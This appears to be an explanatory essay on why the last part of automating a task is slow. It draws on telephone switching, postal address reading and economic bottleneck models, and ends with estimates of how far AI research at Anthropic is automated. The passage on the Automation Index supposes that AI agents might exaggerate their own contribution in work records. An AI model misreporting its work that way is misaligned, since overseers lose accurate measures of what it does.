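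These studies measure the time to reach human level, which may be well short of the highest possible score. One of the longest records near a ceiling is for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Constantin (2017) reports in *Performance Trends in AI* that the best error rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, but was still 0.21% after almost 20. The second halving took about three times as long as the first. The slowdown remains when the error rates are converted to log-odds, though it may partly reflect researchers losing interest in a nearly completed test. Akhtar and colleagues' count of saturated benchmarks can't show how long the last few points took.

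### Telephone switching

Early telephones had no dial. Callers told an operator whom they wanted to speak to, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Full automation here means every telephone in a network can make a local call without an operator.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker, invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889, and the Richmond Fed's *Goodbye, operator* (2019) dates the first automatic exchange to 1892. Yet in 1910 only about 300,000 US subscribers had automatic service, when the country had more than six million telephones. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T, which dominated the US telephone industry, took so long to adopt automatic switching. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919. They made up 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, when a witness told Congress that telephone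 service would be completely mechanised "in a few years". AT&T had taken 21 years to convert that 60%, and it needed another 38 to convert the rest, replacing its last manual exchange in 1978.

The delay before 1919 was partly technical. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic equipment saved little money and gave no better service than operators, who were fast and accurate. The machines took about another decade to match them on both.

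AT&T had also built its business around operators. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers in trouble, so the company needed another way to do each of these jobs. In large cities, a telephone number consisted of an exchange's name and four digits, and callers could not dial the name until engineers thought of printing letters beside the digits on the dial. AT&T's *100 years ago* adds that converting an exchange meant replacing all its telephones and teaching every subscriber to dial.

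After 1919, the main obstacle was that automatic switching saved much less money in small towns. Feigenbaum and Gross model the savings as proportional to the number of possible connections between subscribers, which is *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 for *Q* subscribers. That is about a billion connections for 45,000 subscribers and half a million for 1,000, so the larger exchange would save about 2,000 times as much. By 1940, AT&T had at least partly converted 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. The last exchange to be converted served Santa Catalina Island in California, which had about 2,000 residents.

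Small automatic exchanges were not especially hard to build. Independent companies adopted Strowger's switches early on, and small exchanges were among the first they automated, especially in rural areas where it was difficult to staff a switchboard day and night. AT&T's progress curve would therefore have been a misleading measure of difficulty, since it suggested that small exchanges were the hardest to automate.

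The delay in replacing manual exchanges does not seem to have been peculiar to AT&T, a regulated monopoly. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to replace its exchanges, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991, both under state-owned postal services. These comparisons can't show whether more competition would have shortened the delay.

### Reading addresses on the mail

The US Postal Service (USPS) owned the sorting machines and could automate address reading without asking customers to change how they addressed their mail. Full automation here means that nobody has to read an address to sort the mail.

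Machines had sorted letters with printed addresses since the mid-1960s, but IAPR, an international association for pattern recognition, dates the first systems for handwritten addresses to 1996. Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999) reports that machines could sort about 53% of hand-addressed mail in July 1999. USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center* (2013) reports that they could read nearly 98% of hand-addressed letters by February 2013. The unread share halved about every three years on average.

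When a machine can't read an address, it sends a picture to a remote encoding centre, where a worker called a keyer types in the missing information. USPS opened the first centre in Salt Lake City in 1994.

| Year | Centres | Images per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 19 billion | about 32,000 keyers at the peak |
| 2013 | 2 | 2.4 billion | about 800 in Wichita alone |
| 2015 | 1 | 2 billion | over 1,600 |
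| 2022 | 1 | about 1.1 billion | about 870 keyers |
| 2024 | 1 | about 0.8 billion | over 730 |

The peak and 2022 staff figures come from NALC, the letter carriers' union. The number of images halved about every five years until 2013 and about every seven or eight years after that. In 2013 the manager of the Wichita centre called the centres a "temporary fix". The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) reports that the Salt Lake City centre was supposed to last ten years. The centre turned thirty in April 2024, when it was still receiving about 2.3 million images a day.

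Some of the remaining mail is hard for computers to read because the handwriting is terrible or the address is in an odd place. The mix of mail has also changed. In 2016 computers could read 99% of letters but only about 80% of packages, and the last centre had inherited difficult jobs from the others, such as change-of-address mail. People were also sending fewer handwritten letters. USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) attributes the closures to both this decline and better software, so the fall in staff overstates how much the software improved.

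Letters that machines can't read can be expensive to sort. WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* puts the cost of sorting 1,000 letters at more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine. If machines sorted 98% of letters and people sorted the other 2% by hand, the hand sorting would account for about 18% of the total cost. Keyers avoid most of this cost by typing in the address so that a machine can still sort the letter.

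But each further improvement saves less labour as the remaining work shrinks. If staff numbers are proportional to the number of images, halving the images at the peak would have saved about 16,000 jobs, while halving them in 2024 would have saved about 365. An organisation can therefore stop short of full automation even when the next halving would take no more engineering than the last.

### What a fair sample would need

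Telephone switching and address reading are not a random sample either. Feigenbaum and Gross call AT&T's history a "cautionary tale", and the Salt Lake City centre attracts reporters because it is the last one left. Grace listed what a more random sample of trends would show among the questions AI Impacts had not answered.

To build one, researchers would have to fix a list of tasks before knowing how each turned out. For example, they could draw tasks at random from an official description of jobs in 1990 and define completion for each in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom did something similar on a small scale with their fixed list of open Erdős problems.

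For each task, the researchers would need to record when a machine first met the standard and when most users had adopted it. These dates would be far apart for telephone switching, since small automatic exchanges worked decades before AT&T converted its own. Recording annual spending could also help show whether progress stalled because the remaining work was harder or because less effort went into it.

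The sample would also have to include abandoned and unfinished projects. A study in 1940 that counted only completed automation would have left out telephone switching, and one today would leave out address reading. Dropping such cases makes the last part of automation look faster than it is, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be missing.

Even a random sample would need to be fairly large. If 10 of 30 randomly chosen tasks had a last-mile problem, the true share could plausibly be between about 20% and 50%.

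## How a few unautomated tasks hold back the whole

Most jobs combine many tasks and need all of them done, though histories of automation usually follow one task at a time. Full automation here means that no task in a job takes any of a person's time. A bottleneck task limits total output however fast the others become. While a bottleneck remains, automating the other tasks may bring only small gains, and automating the bottleneck can then bring a very large gain.

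### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. The same reasoning applies to any job whose parts follow one another. Suppose a job takes one hour, and machines do a share *f* of it *s* times faster. That share now takes *f/s* hours and the rest still takes 1 − *f* hours, so the whole job goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f/s*) times faster.

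| Share of the time sped up | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 100 times faster | Machines 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

With extremely fast machines, the total speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*), which is 10 times at 90% automation and 100 times at 99%. At 100%, only the speed of the machines limits it. Automating the final 1% therefore makes a large difference only if the machines are much faster than people. If they are 10 times faster, it raises the total speed-up from 9.2 times to 10.

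The share *f* has to be a share of the original working time. If AI writes 90% of a team's code, but writing code took only a third of the team's time, then *f* is 30% and the team can work at most 1.4 times as fast.

### When quality multiplies

Amdahl's law is about speed, but one badly done task can also spoil the quality of the whole. The economist Michael Kremer described this in 1993 in the O-ring model, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones of Stanford University, who uses the accident as an example of a weak link.

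In Kremer's model, each of *n* tasks has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, and the value of the product is proportional to *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*. Kremer assumed that a firm can't make up for one poor worker by hiring several more. The formula is the same as for the 20-step clerical job, with quality in place of the chance of success.

Improving a task is worth more when the other tasks are done well. If nine tasks each have a quality of 0.9, raising the tenth from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.19 to the product of all ten qualities. If the other nine are perfect, it adds 0.5.

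*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a worker has ten hours for ten tasks, and spending *h* hours on a task gives it a quality of *h*/(*h* + 0.1). With an hour for each task, each has a quality of 0.91, and the product of the ten qualities is 0.39. If machines take over nine tasks at the same quality of 0.91, the worker can spend all ten hours on the last one, which raises its quality to 0.99 and the product to 0.42.

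This also makes the remaining tasks harder to automate, even though all ten tasks in the example are alike. The first machine is worth using if its quality is above 0.84, because it frees an hour for the other nine tasks. The last machine needs a quality above 0.99, because it replaces a person who spends all ten hours on a single task.

Gans and Goldfarb found that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, because automating some tasks raises the value of the bottleneck tasks that workers still do. They also found that a firm may have to automate several tasks together for any of them to be worthwhile. They argue that forecasts that just add up how much of each job AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

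### Weak links in the economy

A missing task does less damage if more of something else can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate an economy's output *Y* from the output *Yᵢ* of each task:

*Y* = (∑ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task with unlimited output adds nothing to the sum. Total output stays finite and can't exceed the output of the scarcest task. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited.

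Suppose machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts, while the output of every other task stayed the same. If the automated tasks had accounted for a share *s* of costs, total output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Tasks with unlimited output, by share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the share of software in US output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
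| 33% (roughly half of all labour) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

The result for 95% depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite studies that mostly put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and they treat this elasticity as an upper limit for σ. The history of computing also suggests a value below 1. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

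The table's figures are for workers who stay in their old jobs. In the simplest case, where people originally did every task and all tasks are alike, letting displaced workers move to the remaining tasks raises the exponent from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). With σ at 0.3, automating 95% of tasks then multiplies output by 72 instead of 3.6. With σ at 0, the formula with the higher exponent is Amdahl's law for infinitely fast machines. But retraining takes time, so the gain would probably begin near the lower figure and grow as people moved into the remaining tasks.

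Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation speeds up invention, which leads to more automation. They compared three cases: machines eventually do every task, 3% of tasks always need people, or the share that needs people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. When they based the simulation on US business since 1950, the three cases looked the same for 75 years, so forecasters in that economy could not have told which one they were in. Incomes in 2060 were only 13% above their old trend. Growth later exploded if machines could do everything, but faded if 3% of tasks always needed people.

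The simulated economy grows much faster if machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, so the equations no longer describe one by that date.

These dates depend on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over, and inferred that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The argument that a few tasks can hold back the rest doesn't depend on this estimate, only on σ being below 1.

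### Handing over several steps at once

Whether a firm gives a task to AI can also depend on the tasks before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI attempt it and check each result until one is right. If each check takes *t* minutes and each AI attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the step takes *t/q* minutes of the person's time on average.

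AI can also do several steps in a row, which the researchers call a chain. The person checks only the final result, so the time is *t*/(*q*₁ × *q*₂ × …), where *t* is the time needed to check the last step. For example, AI might find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and a data scientist would read only the report.

A single step that AI does badly can break such a chain. Suppose a job has five steps, each of which takes 10 minutes to do by hand or 6 minutes to check if AI does it. AI gets four of them right 95% of the time, but the middle one only 10% of the time. The best plan is to do the middle step by hand and give AI the two steps before it and the two after it. This takes 23 minutes, compared with 50 for doing the whole job by hand.

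If AI gets better at the middle step, the job gets no faster until AI's success rate at that step reaches about 32%. Above that, the fastest plan is for AI to do all five steps and the person to check once at the end. At 95%, the job takes less than 8 minutes. Improving this one 10-minute step saves more than 15 minutes because the person also has one fewer check to make.

Giving AI a step that it usually gets wrong can even save time overall. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time, and a person would do that step faster without AI. Choosing the faster method for each step separately takes 35.4 units of time, but letting AI do all three takes 15.6.

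In another example, AI has to do two steps, one much harder than the other. As its success rate on the easier step rises from 50% to 92%, the worker's time falls from 14 units to 10.3. At that point AI is good enough at both steps to do them together, and the time falls to 4 units as the rate rises to 100%. Even when AI improves steadily, most of the time savings therefore come near the end.

The researchers assume that checking the final result takes the same amount of time however many steps AI has done, and that the check catches every mistake. They note that chaining is still worthwhile if each extra step adds a little checking time. Missed mistakes are a more serious problem, because someone reading a well-written report may not notice that it uses the wrong data.

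Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in data on how people use Anthropic's AI at work. The steps that people gave to AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance. Similar steps were more likely to go to AI in jobs where the steps next to them did too. The US government's job descriptions don't list tasks in order, so the researchers had a language model order them. They found the same patterns in business processes that practitioners had documented. Chaining would explain these findings, but another possible explanation is that some jobs use more AI for everything.

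### When human help becomes overhead

A person who checks a machine's work can also make it worse. For example, a checker might catch 80% of the machine's errors but wrongly "correct" 1% of its good answers.

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after the check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 1.2% | about 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% |

The check removes most errors when the machine is wrong 10% of the time, but when the machine is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the same check makes errors ten times as common and wastes the checker's time.

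Chess players went through this change. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in each position. In 2017, a program playing alone won a similar tournament, and the best team of people and programs came third.

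One tournament is weak evidence, but by then programs were so much stronger than people that a person would rarely be right to overrule them. Even so, people could improve on the machine for at least eight years after a computer beat the world champion.

*Augment Engineering* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI tools, applies Amdahl's law to human review and treats review time as a limit that automation can't remove. Chess is a counterexample, at least where the result of a game settles who was right. The claim is more convincing for legal or medical translation, where someone has to take responsibility for the text.

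Checkers may also get worse as they do less of the work. *Augment Engineering* cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who delegated coding tasks entirely to AI understood the code less and were worse at finding faults in it. If checkers catch fewer errors, human review stops being useful earlier, when the machine is still making more mistakes.

### Uses too small to pay for

A task may stay unautomated because too few people do it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* considers a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of their work. A computer vision system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

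Adapting the system costs roughly the same for five bakers as for 500, so a large bakery can spread the cost over more work. If adapting and running it cost $100,000 a year, a bakery would need 35 bakers to break even. Brookings calls this break-even size the minimum viable scale. AT&T faced the same problem with its small telephone exchanges.

The Brookings analysis covers 414 tasks that computer vision could replace in some way. Firms could profitably automate only 23% of this work, measured by the wages paid for it. Even in a firm with more than a million workers, the last 15% of vision tasks would be too small to be worth automating. Costs also have to fall exponentially for the automated share to rise steadily, because each cut in cost brings in smaller uses that save less money.

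Sharing a system changes the result much more. If suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, 88% of the work would be worth automating. A shared system is like the common component in the ten-task example, because many small uses become worthwhile once somebody has paid for it.

The estimates use wages from 2022 and the cost of adapting specialised vision models. A general model that can inspect a photograph of dough after reading a page of instructions should cost much less to adapt, so 23% is probably too low today. Brookings argues that businesses would still have to customise general models. For example, a bakery would need a camera in the right place and a way to remove bad ingredients.

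### More ideas than scientists can test

Some scientists report that AI has already moved their bottlenecks. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years.

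If a laboratory tests 10 ideas a month and its scientists think of 12, its backlog of untested ideas grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of new ideas to 24, the laboratory still tests only 10 a month, and the backlog grows by 14.

Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average. That is enough for someone who works 40 hours a week to do about 1.2 times as much. The article also reports that 46% of these scientists spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking what AI produced.

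These are scientists' own estimates. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, or whether scientists made more discoveries. A longer backlog can be useful if it gives a laboratory better ideas to choose from.

The type of test matters too. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu says that researchers in computational fields can go from idea to tested result without leaving the computer, though they still need computing power and good data. In biology, checking a prediction may require a physical experiment. James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

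*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. These may take up much of a scientist's week, but speeding them up won't shorten an experiment. Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

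### Working around a bottleneck

Some people think these models treat bottlenecks as too rigid. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to economists' belief in weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones. Its main reason is that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

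People can often use what has become abundant to get more out of what is still scarce. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year, and five of them work. If AI helps its scientists choose better ideas, so that 20 work, the laboratory makes four times as many discoveries without running more experiments. Computing power for experiments may be scarce in AI research, and choosing better ideas to test could save some of it in the same way.

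They can also replace the slow task with another one. AlphaFold 2 gave many biologists structures they would otherwise have had to measure, without making X-ray crystallography faster. AT&T's engineers printed letters on the dial, so they did not need a machine that could recognize the spoken name of an exchange.

People also have more reason to work on a bottleneck as the other tasks get cheaper, because removing it becomes more valuable. This did not happen with handwritten addresses, since people were sending fewer letters and each improvement in the software saved less labour than the last. It should happen where customers want much more of the product. If machines already do 99% of a job almost instantly, automating the last 1% could multiply output a hundredfold or more, which would justify spending a lot on a very small task.

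Workarounds of this kind mean a higher σ in the formulas, and firms have more ways to reorganise their work over decades than over a year. Estimates from the past may therefore understate how well people will adapt to AI. But firms have been able to reorganise around cheap computing since 2000, and computers' falling share of income still suggests a σ below 1.

Most workarounds also have a limit. The laboratory that can test only 100 ideas a year can make at most 20 times as many discoveries by choosing better ideas, because at that point every test would succeed. To make more discoveries than that, it would have to run more tests.

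## How much of AI research is automated and what people still do

Experiments in AI research are computer programs, so an AI system could in principle do the whole job by itself. By autumn 2026, AI was doing a large share of this work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But AI systems working without people still did badly at open-ended research.

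Full automation here means that if a leading AI company lost all its technical staff, its progress would slow by less than 25%. This threshold comes from *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026).

### The tasks in AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that make up the work of a leading AI company, such as watching a training run for faults. The table sorts the work into broader groups, based on the features that mattered in driving, translation, protein structure prediction and theorem proving.

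| Work | Can a program check it? | Time and cost of feedback | Is one success enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | No | Often months | Yes, if somebody recognises it |
| Designing experiments | Partly | Hours to weeks of computing | No, a flawed design gives misleading results |
| Writing code | Mostly, with good tests | Minutes, at little cost | Yes, if it passes good tests |
| Running and debugging | Crashes yes, silent errors no | Minutes to days | No, a long run has to keep working |
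| Interpreting results | No | Until somebody repeats or builds on the work | No |
| Scaling up | Yes, by training the large model | Weeks or months, at great expense | Yes, but a company can afford few attempts |
| Coordinating projects | No | Weeks to months | No |

Coding is the part of AI research most like theorem proving, because a program can test thousands of attempts and discard the ones that fail. But the tests are less reliable than Lean. A training program with a small bug may run to the end and produce a slightly worse model, and the researcher may blame the idea rather than the code.

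A researcher choosing questions also needs only occasional successes, but each failure is expensive. If one idea in 100 works and testing each idea costs $10,000 in computing, a discovery costs $1 million on average. A researcher whose ideas work twice as often halves that cost. This is why research taste, the skill of choosing what to pursue and judging what the results mean, is valuable when computing power is scarce.

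Researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas, and coding to be automated first. Progress since then has been very fast on work with a clear standard of success. For example, CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the benchmark's range fifteen months later. But for each paper, people had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and decided that the result was worth publishing.

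### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra, who works at METR, defines three thresholds by imagining that either the people or the AI disappear from AI research. The field reaches adequacy when AI could make at least some progress without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when losing the people would speed progress up.

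Suppose a company makes 1 unit of progress a year with people alone and 2 units with people and AI together.

| Threshold | Units AI would have to make alone |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | More than 0 |
| Parity | More than 1 |
| Full automation, by the 25% limit | More than 1.5 |
| Supremacy | More than 2 |

The company's doubled output shows how much AI adds to people's work, but AI alone might still produce nothing. Farming is similar. Cotra estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, but the machines would stand idle without people. In chess, AI has passed supremacy, because a human partner now only wastes time and money.

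In April 2026 Cotra thought that the automation of AI research was close to adequacy but had probably not reached it. She expected that teams of AI agents working alone would get badly stuck and stop making progress within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might eventually improve on existing AI a little. A company would have no reason to test this by handing its research to agents that could barely do it.

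### Anthropic's Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale that Epoch AI proposed in June. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

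| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, occasional help, or speeding up parts of a task | Under 10% |
| AL3, collaborates | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | 64% to 74% |
| AL4, leads | Most of a task from a general request, with a person supervising | About 26% |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None |

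In February 2026, AI had led less than 1% of the work.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model then assigned the automation level.

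Anthropic therefore relied on its own product, Claude, to judge how much of the work Claude does. Using a separate copy as the grader does little to remove a bias that both copies share, and if agents exaggerate their contribution in the records, the grader may overestimate it. Employees could check Claude's ratings by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing them. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

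Even if the ratings were perfect, the jump from under 1% to 26% may make the change look more sudden than it was. Suppose the six levels divide up a continuous scale, and the tasks' positions on that scale form a bell curve. For 90% of tasks to be above 3 and 26% above 4, the average has to be about 3.7 and the standard deviation about 0.5. With the same spread but an average of 2.8, only 1% of tasks would be above 4. A rise of about 0.9 of a level would therefore account for the whole jump, though that is still fast for six months.

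The AI-led share also depends on how tasks are weighted. If 26 of a researcher's 100 tasks are AI-led and take an hour each, while the others take two hours each, AI leads only 15% of the researcher's working time. A sample from written records may also miss work that leaves little trace, such as thinking about what to try next. When AI makes small experiments easier to run, staff will run more of them, which can raise the AI-led share of tasks even if AI gets no better at the other tasks.

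Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking several measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. This share would not depend on anyone's rating of a task. It would rise if computers replaced staff, but also if a company bought more chips to train larger models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked directly at whether automated work makes Anthropic's models improve faster, which an index of tasks can't show. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

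METR compared the latest year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
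| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| AECI scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In either case, the estimates are for well-specified tasks, which AI companies can most easily measure and train for.

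Anyone looking only at released models could miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of released models fit a single jump with the Mythos model and otherwise steady progress. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation, but outsiders can't test those models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). For example, if a company's progress has gone from 1 unit a year to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the added unit, and without AI the company would be making 1.2 units a year.

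The reasons for the 80% are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the kind of evidence that was missing. It says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

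The public version of the company's August risk report had been more cautious, describing the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The private version also described a true factor above 2 as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

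### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses three steps to estimate this labour uplift, meaning how many times faster people work with AI than without it.

AI progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, which let a company get more from the same compute. Because methods supply only part of the progress, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate if compute keeps growing at the same pace. They have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of the earlier progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 times, partly because AI may not have caused all of the speedup.

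Researchers find better methods by testing ideas, which takes both labour and computing power. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. With no extra compute, increasing the rate of discovery 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that discovers methods faster also uses up the easy ones faster, while its workforce still grows at about the old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift needed is about 10, though substantially higher or lower values are plausible. An uplift of 10 is like giving each researcher ten days of working time per calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they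 would have to coordinate with one another.

The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. The table repeats the first two steps for other rates, giving AI all the credit and leaving out the last step.

| Overall progress | Discovery of methods | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 3 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 |
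| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 |

The square root is also a strong assumption. It implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, whereas economists usually find values below 1 for labour and capital in general. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour would only double the rate of discovery, so AI could not have multiplied it by 2.5 without more compute. If METR's figure is right, either extra labour replaces experiments more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI also helps researchers choose experiments that waste less compute.

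Anthropic's employees informally report an uplift of about 12 from their internal models, close to Cotra's 10. There is some reason to doubt such reports. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools increased their speed by a median of 3 times but the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. The same month, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its framing, and the company's decision to count a missing answer as a "no". That survey had supported the opposite conclusion, that AI was far from automating research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even an uplift of 4 very unlikely for the Mythos model.

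The amount of code merged is another rough check. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, that would mean eight times as many projects, but people may also write more code because it has become easier to write. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models and found an uplift above 2 in all of them, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

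By Amdahl's law, an uplift of 10 is possible only if at most a tenth of the original work is unaccelerated. An uplift that large is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's index. Suppose the index measures shares of working time, and AI speeds up the 9% of work in which it only assists by a factor of 1.5. That work would still take 6% of the original total time, leaving 4% for the other 91% of the work, which would have to go about 23 times as fast. But people still direct the AI closely in most of that 91%. Researchers can partly get around this limit by moving to projects that AI speeds up the most. Unless such moves explain the discrepancy, the uplift is probably below 10, or the index understates how much AI does.

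### What AI does without people

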